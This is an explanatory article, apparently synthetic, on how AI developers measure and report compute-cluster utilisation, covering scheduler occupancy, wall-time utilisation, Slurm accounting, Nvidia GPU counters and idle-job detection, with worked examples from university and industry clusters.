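# How AI developers measure and report the use of their computing clusters

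## From installed chips to useful arithmetic

In AI development, a cluster is a large group of computers that a developer operates as a single machine. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) uses the word for any amount of computing power ("compute") that works as one system, even if its parts are in different places. Operators usually put the parts in one data centre because communication over long distances reduces efficiency. The largest clusters hold hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers use clusters to train models, run research experiments and answer customers' requests. They express how much of a cluster is in use as a percentage, called utilisation. Several different percentages share that name, and on the same cluster one can be near 100% while another is below 10%.

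The specialised chips are accelerators, processors used to train and run AI models. Most of the calculations involved can be done in parallel, and accelerators are far more effective at such work than an ordinary computer's central processor (CPU), as AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* explains. Accelerators include Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips.

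Developers measure the work of AI chips in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. Nvidia's H100, a GPU that the industry uses as a yardstick, has a peak speed of 1,979 teraFLOP/s, or about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, on eight-bit numbers. The figure comes from *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI chips and data centres. In mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was that of xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. One H100 running constantly at its eight-bit peak would need about 8,000 years to perform that many operations.

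### Jobs and schedulers

Users of a cluster submit jobs, each consisting of a program and a request for a number of accelerators. Another program, the scheduler, decides when each job starts and which chips it gets. *Kant* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduler of the same name from the Chinese equipment maker ZTE. A new job enters the queue of the team or customer that submitted it. Kant checks the request first against that team's or customer's quota for the type of chip, then against the chips that are free. If either check fails, the job waits.

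Training a large model splits one computation across many accelerators that must work together. Kant therefore starts such a job only when every accelerator it needs is free at once, a rule that engineers call gang scheduling. Under this rule, if the job at the head of the queue needs 1,000 accelerators and only 600 are free, a strict first-come, first-served scheduler leaves all 600 idle. Kant can instead use them to run smaller jobs from further back in the queue, and it stops those jobs to free the accelerators once the large job has waited beyond a set limit.

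Research experiments load a cluster less evenly. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* describes how a developer runs experiments at many different scales before the training run that produces a finished model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* attributes most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 to research and experiments rather than final training runs. Zeng and colleagues report that in clusters of tens of thousands of GPUs, over 90% of jobs use fewer than 8 GPUs and together take less than a tenth of the GPU time, while jobs on 256 GPUs or more take over half of it.

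The load from inference, or serving customers, rises and falls with the number and complexity of their requests, so Uptime Institute expects inference servers to show lower utilisation than training servers (*GPU utilization is a confusing metric*, 2025). An operator that wants quick answers at the busiest hour has to keep accelerators that sit idle in quiet hours. Inference is also scheduled differently from training. Copies of a smaller model can start one by one, and Kant spreads them over different servers so that a single failure does not stop the service. The largest models need several whole servers for one copy, so placing them involves some of the same difficulties as placing a training job.

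### The chain

Between an accelerator in a data centre and a calculation that a model needs, capacity drops out at several points.

| Stage | What counts | What drops out before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Installed | Accelerators in place | Chips that are faulty or under repair |
| Available | Accelerators that work and can take a job | Chips for which there is no job, or no job that fits |
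| Allocated | Accelerators that a job or a reservation holds | Time in which the job starts up, or waits for data or for other chips |
| Active | Accelerators that are executing work | Data movement, repeated calculation, work below peak speed |
| Useful arithmetic | Operations that the model needs in theory | |

A company may own chips that are not yet installed. Chip makers book a sale on delivery, and Epoch AI notes that chips may then sit in storage, travel between sites or await installation. The cloud company CoreWeave disclosed an installation time of about three months, which it had cut to weeks by late 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 74% of Meta's own AI computing power was operational at the end of 2025, with a plausible range from 62% to 91%. The rest could not yet do any work, unlike idle chips, which are ready for work but have none.

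A chip can be available but have no job even while jobs are queuing. For example, if four servers have one free GPU each, a job that needs four GPUs in one server cannot start. Zeng and colleagues measured this fragmentation on a cluster of 8,000 GPUs as the share of servers that were partly filled. When the Kant scheduler placed new jobs on partly filled servers first, that share fell from an average of 8.5% to below 1%, and the median share of GPUs allocated to jobs rose by about 4.6%. They also caution that the allocated share may be low simply because there are too few jobs, whatever the scheduler does.

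The drop from allocated to active accelerators can be much larger. A job normally has exclusive use of its accelerators, so other jobs can't use them even when they are mostly idle. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), a monitoring study of one GPU cluster, found that half of the jobs averaged below 5% on a measure of activity in the GPU's processing units, and that over 70% used less than a fifth of the GPU's memory. These percentages count every job equally, regardless of how much GPU time it used. If small jobs were as common on that cluster, and used as little GPU time, as on the clusters Zeng and colleagues describe, the cluster as a whole was busier than the typical job.

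The unit changes along the chain, from chips in the early stages to accelerator-hours (or GPU-hours) once time is included, and finally to FLOPs. An accelerator-hour is one accelerator for one hour, and a reader needs to know whether a job held the accelerator or used it. A job that holds eight accelerators for three hours but computes for only one of those hours has held 24 accelerator-hours and used 8. Kant counts from when the scheduler reserves the chips, so its total includes the minutes in which the server is still fetching the job's software.

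A utilisation figure is a quantity from one stage of the chain divided by a quantity from an earlier stage, so readers can interpret it only if they know both quantities and the period of the average. Uptime Institute gives two such figures for training. GPU servers are operational 80% of the time on average, and while they run, even well-optimised models reach only 35% to 45% of the performance that the chips can deliver. The second figure leaves out the hours when the servers are not running. If both figures hold for the same servers, the arithmetic achieved over the whole period is 28% to 36% of what was possible. Taking 40% as the middle of the second range, an operator could accurately report the cluster's utilisation as 80%, 40% or 32%.

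The choice of denominator can change the result just as much. Kant's allocation ratio divides the GPUs that jobs occupy by the GPUs that are available, so a cluster with a tenth of its chips out of order can still reach 100%. Dividing by installed chips instead would give 90%. The measurement period matters most for inference, where the load in the busiest hour of the day is very different from the monthly average.

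### Adding up unlike chips

Fractions of a cluster are simplest when all its chips are alike. Large developers own or rent several generations of chips from several makers, and a count of chips would treat an old GPU and a new one as equal. The usual remedy is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses a fleet as a number of Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) computes it from peak speed on eight-bit numbers:

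H100e = number of chips × (peak eight-bit speed of the chip ÷ peak eight-bit speed of the H100)

Epoch AI then adds up the results for each type of chip. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e, and Amazon's Trainium2, with a peak of 1,299 teraFLOP/s, counts as about 0.66. At the end of 2025, the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis held 200,000 GPUs from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 30,000 from the newer Blackwell generation. Together, these 230,000 chips count as about 276,000 H100e. For chips that cannot calculate with eight-bit numbers, Epoch AI uses their 16-bit speed instead.

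Peak arithmetic speed is only one possible basis for the conversion. A chip that serves customers also has to hold long texts in memory and exchange data quickly with neighbouring chips, and Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposed an Inference Performance Index that accounts for both. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once in an agentic task, in which a model works through many steps on its own. Each request in the calculation comes with about 262,000 tokens (fragments of text) that the system has already processed and stored, and adds about 1,000 new ones. Nvidia's GB300 has about 2.5 times the peak eight-bit speed of its older H200, but it is worth 8 H200s by the index, according to a Russian news report on Epoch AI's work, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

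The choice of measure changes conclusions about the whole industry. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li calculated that the world's stock of AI chips grew 2.6-fold by eight-bit compute and 4.6-fold by capacity for agentic inference between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up half of the stock by the first measure and about 73% by the second. The inference index is itself calculated from specifications. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* also reports that, in a check with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered only about half of the throughput that the index predicts. Peak arithmetic is still the more natural basis for comparison with training totals, which are also counts of operations, but neither measure shows how much work a chip has actually done.

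### Capacity, allocation and utilisation

Capacity, allocation and utilisation are separate measures of a company's compute. Capacity is how much compute the company has, measured in units such as chips or H100e. Allocation is how that capacity is divided among purposes such as research, training, serving customers and safety work. Utilisation is the fraction of the capacity, or of the share assigned to one purpose, that does work. A company that assigns 60% of its accelerators to research and leaves half of those idle still has a research allocation of 60%.

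Epoch AI's estimate of the compute available to Meta Superintelligence Labs, the part of Meta that develops its most advanced models, starts from the roughly 2.3 million H100e that Meta owned at the end of 2025. About 1.7 million of these were running. Epoch AI assigns roughly half of the running chips to the laboratory and the rest to Meta's core business, such as the systems that recommend content and advertisements. Adding some rented compute gives the laboratory about 1 million H100e, with a plausible range from 0.6 to 1.6 million. Most of that uncertainty comes from the split between the laboratory and the core business. The estimate does not account for how busy the chips are, because Epoch AI counts compute as "used" when a developer has it available for operation.

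Measuring capacity also requires deciding which chips to count as a developer's. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their chips from cloud companies, while Google rents out a large part of the compute it owns. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Anthropic's or OpenAI's models from their own data centres, and whether those chips are counted can change an estimate of either developer's capacity by 10% to 25%.

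Allocation figures depend on the unit of measurement. Google told investors in February 2026 that just over half of its machine-learning compute for the year would go to its cloud business. Epoch AI could not establish whether that share was measured in electrical power, money, FLOP/s or something else. These measures can give different shares when a company uses both old and new chips. The same caution applies to the allocation figures that Anthropic published in September 2026.

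Outsiders ask how developers use compute because it is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, whereas chips are physical objects that draw a great deal of power and come from few suppliers. Sastry and colleagues describe compute as detectable, excludable (an authority can deny access to it) and quantifiable. They discuss policy options including mandatory reports of training compute and measures to change the overall pace of AI progress. Reporting rules cover the total operations that go into a single model, measured in FLOP, rather than a utilisation rate. Proposals to limit the compute used to make models more capable depend on how developers allocate their compute, and those of November 2026 would have outside auditors check that allocation. Utilisation matters when someone asks whether a developer under such a limit has idle chips for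 other work or would first have to stop something it is already doing.

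## Nominal occupancy and wall-time utilisation

The utilisation figures that are easiest to produce come from the scheduler, because it has to keep track of which job holds which accelerators. Operators use these records to calculate two measures. Nominal occupancy is the share of accelerators assigned to a job, a user or a reservation at a given moment, whether or not they are computing:

Nominal occupancy = accelerators assigned at that moment ÷ total accelerators at that moment

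Wall-time utilisation covers a period, such as a day or a year. It is the share of accelerator-hours during which a job was running on the device, measured by the clock:

Wall-time utilisation = accelerator-hours with a job running ÷ total accelerator-hours in the period

"Running" means only that the job has started and has not yet ended. Suppose jobs hold all 100 accelerators of a cluster from noon to midnight and 50 of them for the rest of the day. Nominal occupancy is 100% at 3 p.m. and 50% at 3 a.m. Wall-time utilisation for the day is 1,800 accelerator-hours out of 2,400, or 75%. This equals the average occupancy over the day because only jobs hold accelerators; a reservation with no job in it would raise occupancy but not wall-time utilisation.

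"Nominal occupancy" has no settled definition, and operators and researchers use several names for similar quantities. The closest equivalent is the Kant scheduler's ratio of occupied to available GPUs, which Zeng and colleagues call the GPU Allocation Ratio. To measure a whole period, they divide the GPU-hours allocated to jobs by the GPU-hours available, and they call the result both the Scheduling Occupancy Rate and the Scheduling Occupation Ratio. NC State University's *Slurm Cluster Status* page lists the share of allocated GPUs as "occupancy". One reading shows 0%, with none of 30 GPUs allocated, but the figure could change greatly within a few hours.

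The same words can also refer to other measures. *GPU Occupancy* (Sam, 2025), an article from the software vendor Clusterfudge, defines occupancy as the percentage of time during which at least one program was attached to a GPU. This figure covers a period and comes from the GPU's own list of programs, not from the scheduler. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing*, define GPU utilisation as the fraction of available GPU-hours that running workloads actively use. They measure it with counters on the chips, so unlike wall-time utilisation, it excludes time when a job holds a GPU without computing. Nvidia's "SM occupancy" describes how many threads are resident on a chip's processing units and is unrelated to the assignment of chips to jobs.

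### From job records to percentages

Slurm, a scheduler that many research clusters use, records each job's start time, end time and number of assigned GPUs. Multiplying the job's duration in hours by the number of GPUs gives the GPU-hours allocated to the job.

The University of Chicago's Data Science Institute runs a shared GPU cluster for research and teaching, and publishes usage figures from Slurm's records on a site called *DSI Cluster Impact*. According to the institute's *Methodology*, a program collects the job records every night and adds up the GPU-hours for each day. It divides a job that runs past midnight between the two days, so a job that holds four GPUs from 8 p.m. to 2 a.m. adds 16 GPU-hours to the first day and 8 to the second. For a job still running, it counts only the hours so far. Each run recalculates the previous seven days, because records in Slurm's database can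 take time to become final.

The total hours come from a Slurm command that sorts the cluster's time into categories. SchedMD's *sreport*, the manual page for this command from the company that develops Slurm, defines them for nodes, which are individual servers:

- Allocated: a job or an active reservation holds the node.
- Down: the node is out of order, or an operator has withdrawn it from use.
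- Planned down: the node is under scheduled maintenance, switched off, or listed for future use.
- Planned: the node is free while jobs are waiting, but those jobs cannot start because of their size or duration.
- Idle: none of the above applies.

"Reported" time is the total for which Slurm has records. The same categories apply to GPUs if the operator asks for GPU-hours. The Institute calculates three figures from them:

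Utilisation of available hours = allocated ÷ (reported − down − planned down)

Utilisation of installed hours = allocated ÷ reported

Availability = (reported − down − planned down) ÷ reported

A sample one-day record in the University of Chicago Data Science Institute's *Open Data* has 3,360 reported GPU-hours, or 24 hours for each of 140 GPUs. GPUs were down for 288 of these hours, leaving 3,072 available (91.4%). Jobs held 1,843.5 hours, so utilisation was 60.0% of the available hours and 54.9% of the reported hours. The remaining 1,228.5 available hours are listed as idle, which would include any hours in Slurm's "planned" category, when free GPUs could not take the jobs in the queue.

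### The University of Chicago figures

For the year to date, the University of Chicago Data Science Institute's *Utilization* page gives a utilisation of 77.7% of available hours and 73.5% of installed hours, with an availability of 94.6%. The Institute gives no end date for this period. The three figures fit together because available hours cancel out:

(allocated ÷ available) × (available ÷ installed) = allocated ÷ installed

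0.777 × 0.946 = 0.735

The cluster delivered 810,100 GPU-hours over the same period. Dividing this by the two utilisation figures gives about 1.04 million available and 1.10 million installed GPU-hours. Roughly 230,000 available GPU-hours were not allocated because there were no suitable jobs, almost four times the 60,000 or so that were unavailable because of faults and maintenance.

The Institute calls utilisation "the number most easily massaged", so it publishes the figure both as a share of available hours and as a share of installed hours. An operator who recorded 100,000 of the idle hours as downtime would raise the share of available hours from 77.7% to about 86% without running any more jobs. Availability would fall, and the share of installed hours would stay at 73.5%. A reader who has only the share of available hours can't detect such a change.

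All three figures weight every GPU equally. According to the University of Chicago Data Science Institute's *Current Cluster Information*, the cluster's 140 GPUs range from 32 A40s, an older and slower model, to 20 H200s. The cluster's Slurm records do not retain which model a job used. The Institute notes that the newest GPUs are the most sought after, so the older ones were probably idle more often. If so, the 22% of available GPU-hours that were idle represented less than 22% of the cluster's available computing power.

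The Institute labels its figures "Allocated, not measured". Slurm's records show that a job held a GPU, but not whether the GPU was busy. The Institute has not yet installed monitoring software to read activity from the chips. It states that any dashboard without such readings reports allocation, even if the figure is labelled GPU utilisation. Slurm can collect some activity data for individual jobs, but according to SchedMD's documentation, the cluster-wide report shows zeros in place of these data.

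Job records also don't show whether the work was useful. A job that crashes after ten hours and loses its results counts for as many GPU-hours as a successful job of the same size and length. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* reports that about 34% of the jobs on a university cluster ran until they hit their time limit. Some users had planned for this, for example by saving intermediate results, but others had underestimated the time they needed and lost the work. SchedMD warns that the recorded total of hours can also exceed the actual utilisation if a cluster lets jobs share the same resources.

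### Hard cases

The two definitions give the following answers when it is unclear whether an accelerator is in use.

| Case | Nominal occupancy | Wall-time utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved but empty node | Used | Not used |
| Job waiting for data | Used | Used |
| Hot spare (a working chip kept free to replace a failed one) | Not used, unless a job or reservation holds it | Not used, unless a job holds it |
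| Job holding eight chips and using one | All eight used | All eight used |
| New rack not yet in service | Left out of the total | Left out of the total |

**Reserved but empty node.** Slurm's own report counts most active reservations as allocated time even if no job is running in them, which departs from the strict definition of wall-time utilisation. SchedMD's *Advanced Resource Reservation Guide* gives the example of two users who reserve ten nodes for an hour every day from noon. If neither user submits a job, Slurm records the ten node-hours as used and attributes five to each of them. Slurm normally records a maintenance reservation as planned downtime. The Chicago formulas use Slurm's categories, so the 77.7% may include some empty reservations. Kant's GPU Allocation Ratio would exclude them because it counts only GPUs that jobs occupy.

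Zeng and colleagues describe a job that holds eight GPUs but computes little because its data arrive too slowly. Nominal occupancy and wall-time utilisation both count all eight GPUs from the job's start to its end. Only a measure of activity on the chip would show the wait.

**Hot spare.** Training runs on thousands of chips have frequent failures, and a spare lets the run resume without waiting for a repair. A free spare counts towards the total chips but not the assigned ones, so it lowers both measures. If an operator keeps 20 of 1,000 accelerators free as spares, neither measure can exceed 98%. Sam suggests that a cluster with such a reserve should reach a peak occupancy of between 90% and 98%. However, the result also depends on how the operator classifies the spares. Reserved spares count as occupied, while Slurm treats switched-off spares as planned downtime and removes them from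 the available hours. Spares within the training job's own allocation count as used under both measures. An outsider who sees 2% of a cluster idle therefore cannot tell whether those chips are spares or are simply not needed.

The Institute illustrates the limits of its figures with a job that holds eight GPUs but uses only one. In Slurm's records, this job looks the same as one that keeps all eight fully busy. Sam attributes the problem partly to researchers who copy the settings of an earlier job and request more GPUs than they need. His own measure would detect the job, because it counts a GPU with no program attached as unoccupied. It would still count a GPU as occupied if its program is doing nothing.

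**New rack not yet in service.** The effect of a new rack on utilisation depends on when the developer adds its chips to the total. The Institute records when each group of GPUs entered service and counts them only from that date. Without these dates, every purchase would lower the utilisation figures for earlier years. Slurm likewise counts a node only while it belongs to the cluster, but a node already listed for future use counts as planned downtime and so lowers utilisation as a share of reported hours. The effect can be large for a developer that is expanding quickly. If jobs hold 900 of 1,000 accelerators in service and another 250 are awaiting installation, occupancy is 90% of the chips in service but 72% of the chips the company owns.

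### High occupancy with little computing

A scheduler assigns accelerators to jobs, and its designers judge it by how many it assigns. Zeng and colleagues list a higher GPU Allocation Ratio among the marks of a better scheduler, along with shorter waiting times and other criteria. Starting small jobs in the gaps left by large ones raised their measure of allocated GPU-hours by a median of 3.6%, but this does not change how a job uses the GPUs it is assigned. With enough jobs in the queue, a good scheduler can bring occupancy close to 100% even if many of those jobs do very little computation.

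*Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (Zhang and Liao, 2026) uses the term "ineffective occupancy" for cases where a job holds GPUs but never becomes ready to run. It measures these cases in production records released by the Chinese technology company Alibaba. After a job receives its GPUs, it still has to download its software, start up and prepare to compute, and the records include a label for whether it ever became ready. In 52.7% of about 40 million labelled records, the job never did. Only one record showed a request for more GPUs than the chosen machine had, so a shortage of GPUs on the machine was not the cause.

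The 52.7% figure for Alibaba counts records, not GPU-hours, so it does not mean that 52.7% of GPU time was wasted. Half of the records last 25 minutes or less, while the average duration is over five hours. A group's share of jobs can differ widely from its share of GPU time. On the university cluster in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, about 18% of jobs never used their GPUs, but most of these lasted less than a minute, and together they took only 2.8% of the reserved GPU time.

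The share of jobs that became ready also varied by type of work. About 80% of Alibaba's records are for offline inference, in which a model processes stored data with no user waiting for an answer. Only 42% of these became ready, compared with 92% of training jobs. A developer that uses its cluster mainly for training would probably see much less ineffective occupancy of this kind. The "ready" label is indirect evidence because it records a job's status rather than the activity of its chips.

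Zhang and Liao simulated how much of a full cluster such jobs could hold. They submitted a sample of the Alibaba jobs to three model clusters, two synthetic and one based on a snapshot of the real machines. The jobs requested between 1 and 2.5 times as many GPUs as each cluster had. When the scheduler admitted jobs in order of arrival, it assigned 98.5% of the GPUs on average, but jobs that had never become ready held 43.6% of all GPUs, and jobs that could run held about 55%.

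Zhang and Liao then changed only the order in which jobs were admitted. They trained a statistical model to predict whether a job would become ready from nine attributes, such as the type of job and the GPU model, and admitted the jobs most likely to become ready first. The share of GPUs held by jobs that never became ready fell from 43.6% to 27.2%. The share of GPUs assigned was still 98.5%, so nobody could have detected the change from the occupancy figure alone.

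The simulation shows what occupancy can hide, but not how much it hides on a real cluster. The 43.6% is a share of GPUs at a single moment and does not account for how long each job would hold them. Zhang and Liao also assume that a job's readiness does not depend on when it starts, although in practice starting many jobs at once on one machine could cause some to fail. The simulated load was also heavier than the real one. Over the period of the Alibaba records, jobs requested only about 43% of the GPU-hours that the cluster could supply. When simulated requests just equalled the number of GPUs, the new order made a difference of only 2.4 percentage points.

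Slow jobs can also inflate wall-time utilisation, because they hold their GPUs for longer. On a cluster of 200 GPUs, a job that holds 100 of them for ten hours takes up 1,000 of the day's 4,800 GPU-hours, or 21%. If slow storage makes the same job take twenty hours, its share rises to 42%, although it does the same amount of useful computation. Zeng and colleagues similarly warn that a high figure may result from long-running jobs rather than efficient scheduling.

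## CPU time and measures of device activity

Long before AI clusters existed, operators of shared computers needed to distinguish between holding a processor and using it. They compared a program's wall time, the time that passes on a clock while it runs, with its CPU time, the time processors spend executing its instructions. When a program waits for a file or a network reply, the operating system usually gives the processor to another program, and the waiting program's wall time keeps increasing while its CPU time does not. A program can also run on several cores (the independent processors inside a CPU) at once, and four cores busy for an hour add up to four core-hours of CPU time.

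CPU-time utilisation compares this total with the time the job could have used:

CPU-time utilisation = CPU time ÷ (elapsed time × number of cores held)

A job that holds 16 cores for 10 hours can use up to 160 core-hours of CPU time. If it uses 40, its CPU-time utilisation is 25%, but its wall-time utilisation is 100% because it ran for all 10 hours. The 25% could mean that four cores worked constantly and twelve did nothing, or that all 16 worked a quarter of the time. It also doesn't measure the value of the work, because a program uses CPU time even while it repeatedly checks whether its data have arrived.

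Monitoring software can also misreport CPU use. *Could My Job Run Faster?*, a guide from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, warns users about two errors in the popular tool Weights & Biases. The tool measures CPU use across a whole server, even if the job holds only some of its cores. By default, it also tracks only a job's main process, not the helper processes that load data, so it can underreport CPU use.

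### Why accelerators need other measures

For a job on a GPU, CPU time counts only the time used by the server's ordinary processor, which runs the main program and sends work to the GPU. The CPU may have little to do while the GPU calculates at full speed, or it may be busy preparing data while the GPU waits.

The time a CPU core spends executing is a reasonable measure of its use, because a core is either executing a program or not. The same measure doesn't work for a GPU, which contains many processing units that can each hold a large number of threads, or separate sequences of instructions. Nvidia calls these units streaming multiprocessors (SMs). Sample output in Nvidia's *Profiling*, part of the manual for its monitoring software, lists 108 SMs on an A100 GPU, with room for 2,048 threads each. The GPU counts as "busy" if even one of these roughly 221,000 threads is running.

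Operators therefore rely on counters built into the chip. Nvidia's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) reads most of them as averages over an interval of one second by default and a tenth of a second at the shortest. The university study *Plenty of Room in the Middle* took ten readings a second and found a job on 16 GPUs, probably AI training, in which the GPUs were idle for one second out of every seven, presumably while they waited for each other. A one-minute average would hide these pauses and show only a steady, somewhat lower level of activity.

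### Nvidia's counters

The best-known measure is "GPU utilisation", which Nvidia's standard command-line tool, nvidia-smi, displays. Nvidia's *nvmlUtilization_t* defines it as the percentage of time in the last sample period during which at least one kernel was executing. A kernel is a program that runs on the GPU, and kernels of any size count equally. The sample period lasts between a sixth of a second and one second, depending on the product.

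A user on Nvidia's developer forum demonstrated this in *Some questions on GPU utilization* with a kernel that ran one thread in an endless loop, calculating nothing and occupying only one SM. The user expected a reading of one divided by the number of SMs, but the tool showed 100%. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* repeated the experiment on an A100 with a looping kernel that ran on a varying number of SMs. With one of the 108 SMs in use, the tool could still report 100%, although the correct share was 0.9%. GPU utilisation is more informative when it is low, because a reading near zero does mean that the GPU is doing almost nothing. CoreWeave's guide for customers calls the figure an "occupancy signal", which is easy to confuse with the scheduler's count of assigned chips and with Nvidia's separate measure of SM occupancy.

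SM activity accounts for the number of SMs in use. Threads run in groups of 32, called warps. Nvidia defines SM activity as the fraction of time in which an SM had at least one active warp, averaged over all SMs. The endless loop on one of 108 SMs has an SM activity of 0.9%. A kernel has an SM activity of 20% if it uses a fifth of the SMs for the whole interval or all of them for a fifth of it.

However, a warp waiting for data from memory also counts as active, so SM activity can reach 100% while the chip calculates very little. Nvidia calls a value of at least 80% "necessary, but not sufficient" for effective use and says that a value below 50% probably indicates ineffective use. The average also depends on which samples it includes. In a post about its profiling tool Nsight Systems, Nvidia reports SM activity of 70% over a sample workload's whole timeline, 77% over the periods in which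 the GPU was busy, and 79% over the samples with any SM activity.

SM occupancy is the number of warps resident on an SM divided by the maximum number it can hold. When one warp has to wait, the SM can switch to another, so higher occupancy helps programs that spend a lot of time waiting for memory. Once the SM has enough warps to stay busy during these waits, adding more brings no benefit. One participant in *Some questions on GPU utilization* described a kernel that performed very well at 18% occupancy.

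*Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) distinguishes two maximums for SM occupancy, the hardware limit of 64 warps per SM and a lower limit that depends on how much on-chip memory and other resources each kernel needs. For the language-model kernels it studied, the lower limit was typically 8 to 12 warps. A kernel that could have 12 warps on an SM and has 9 has an occupancy of 75% by its own limit and 14% by the hardware limit. Mila's guide instead describes SM occupancy as the fraction of the GPU's computing units that are actively working, which is closer to SM activity.

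Tensor-pipe activity is the fraction of clock cycles in which the GPU's tensor cores are executing instructions. Tensor cores are units that do nothing but multiply matrices, the operation that dominates the arithmetic of AI models. According to Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, the tensor cores in one SM of an H100 perform 4,096 operations per cycle on 16-bit numbers, whereas the ordinary arithmetic units perform 256 on 32-bit numbers. For AI work, this counter comes closest to measuring how hard the chip is calculating, but Pedersen and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, identify several sources of error:

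- The counter measures cycles, and a GPU lowers its clock speed to limit heat and power. At half the clock speed, the same tensor-pipe activity means half as many operations per second.
- Software divides large matrices into tiles of fixed size and fills incomplete tiles with zeros. The counter includes the multiplication of these zeros. For large matrices with convenient dimensions, the extra work averaged 2% to 3%, but for small ones it could exceed 50%.
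- The counter misses calculations on the ordinary arithmetic units.

Nvidia's Overall FLOP Utilization corrects the first error by combining tensor-pipe activity with clock speed. CoreWeave says that high GPU utilisation with low tensor-pipe activity is normal for programs that spend most of their time moving data through memory or between chips. Low tensor-pipe activity may therefore reflect the type of work rather than a fixable fault.

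The four counters can give very different readings for the same GPU. The values below are calculated from the counters' definitions for an idealised GPU with 100 SMs that can each hold 64 warps.

| What runs on the GPU | GPU utilisation | SM activity | SM occupancy | Tensor-pipe activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One thread in an endless loop | 100% | 1% | 0.02% | 0% |
| 64 warps on every SM, all waiting for memory | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
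| 8 warps on every SM, multiplying matrices without a pause | 100% | 100% | 12.5% | 100% |
| The same 8 warps per SM, but on only 20 SMs | 100% | 20% | 2.5% | 20% |
| The same 8 warps on every SM, but for a fifth of the time | 20% | 20% | 2.5% | 20% |

Power draw measures the electricity that a GPU consumes, not its work. It can expose the endless loop, as when the forum user's GPU drew only 67 of a permitted 300 watts at 100% utilisation. Mila's guide recommends power as a quick check and says that a high value is usually a good sign of active use.

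A moderate power reading is harder to interpret. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, monitored 756 GPUs on an academic cluster for 31 days. One of them, an L40S, drew about 110 watts while a program was loaded but inactive, and about 35 watts once the program had ended. In their tests, a CPU's power fell much more closely in line with its idle time than a GPU's did. A GPU with no program running may not show a low reading immediately either. A sample log in Mila's guide shows two L40S GPUs that each drew slightly over 100 watts with no running programs and 0% utilisation.

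### When a GPU counts as idle

To label a GPU "idle", an operator has to choose a counter, a threshold and a minimum duration. The rules in use differ in all three.

| Rule | Counter | Level | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, research clusters | GPU utilisation | No activity | One hour without interruption |
| Li and colleagues, RMIT University | GPU utilisation | Below 5% | 30 minutes |
| Mila | SM occupancy | Below 15% | Two weeks |
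| Lei and colleagues | All available compute and memory counters, and data traffic | Below 5%, with traffic below 1 GB/s | 5 seconds |

In *Making GPU Clusters More Efficient with NVIDIA Data Center Monitoring Tools*, Nvidia explains that it chose a one-hour limit because normal jobs pause while they download software, load data or save their progress, and a shorter limit could count these jobs as idle. Li and colleagues use a 30-minute rule to find GPUs that others could take over. A job that spends 40 minutes on a download before it starts to compute is idle under their rule but not under Nvidia's. A job that computes for one minute every half hour also never counts as idle under Nvidia's rule.

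The five-second rule counts many more pauses. Among jobs of at least two hours, Lei and colleagues found that GPUs spent 15% of their time with a program loaded but inactive, and another 24% with no program loaded. The 15% leaves out pauses of less than five seconds, so it is a conservative figure.

Mila's rule differs in that it covers inefficient use as well as inactivity. According to Mila's *Compute Utilization Dashboard*, users whose SM occupancy stays below 15% for two weeks receive a "waste notification". The endless loop would pass Nvidia's rule and the 30-minute rule indefinitely, but Mila's would catch it. But Mila measures occupancy against the hardware maximum. A language-model kernel that can have only 8 of 64 warps on an SM can't exceed 12.5%, so Mila's rule would flag it even if it kept the tensor cores fully busy.

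The threshold also creates a sharp jump in Mila's statistics. The dashboard lists the unused part of a job's compute as "critical waste" if the job is below 15% and as "acceptable idle" if it is above. A job at 14% therefore adds 86% of its compute to critical waste, while a job at 16% adds none. A change in the reported waste may mean only that some jobs have moved slightly across the threshold.

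### Nvidia's clean-up of idle jobs

Nvidia used its one-hour rule to reduce waste on its own research clusters. Its engineers matched GPU utilisation readings with Slurm's job records to find jobs that left their GPUs idle. Some of these jobs only processed data on the CPU and did not need a GPU. Others had reserved all the GPUs in a server but used only a few, had got stuck, or were interactive sessions that users had left open.

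The engineers then built a service that ended jobs after prolonged inactivity and returned their GPUs to the pool. Users could adjust the time limit for jobs they expected to have long pauses. A second tool looked for jobs that reserved whole servers but used only some of the GPUs, and a third cancelled long chains of follow-on jobs that were no longer needed. Nvidia also showed researchers the idle time of their own jobs and worked directly with the teams that caused the most.

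Idle waste fell from about 5.5% to about 1%. If these are shares of GPU time, the reduction would free the equivalent of 450 GPUs in a cluster of 10,000. Nvidia made all the changes as part of one programme, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The remaining 1% understates the total waste because the rule covers only GPUs with no activity for a full hour. Nvidia considers jobs that use their GPUs inefficiently a more frequent problem than jobs that don't use them at all.

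A one-hour limit would also have worked on the university cluster in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*. Most jobs that never used their GPUs were too short for the limit to detect, but jobs longer than eight hours accounted for about three quarters of the GPU time wasted this way, and the limit would have caught those jobs early.

### The CPUs that GPU-hours leave out

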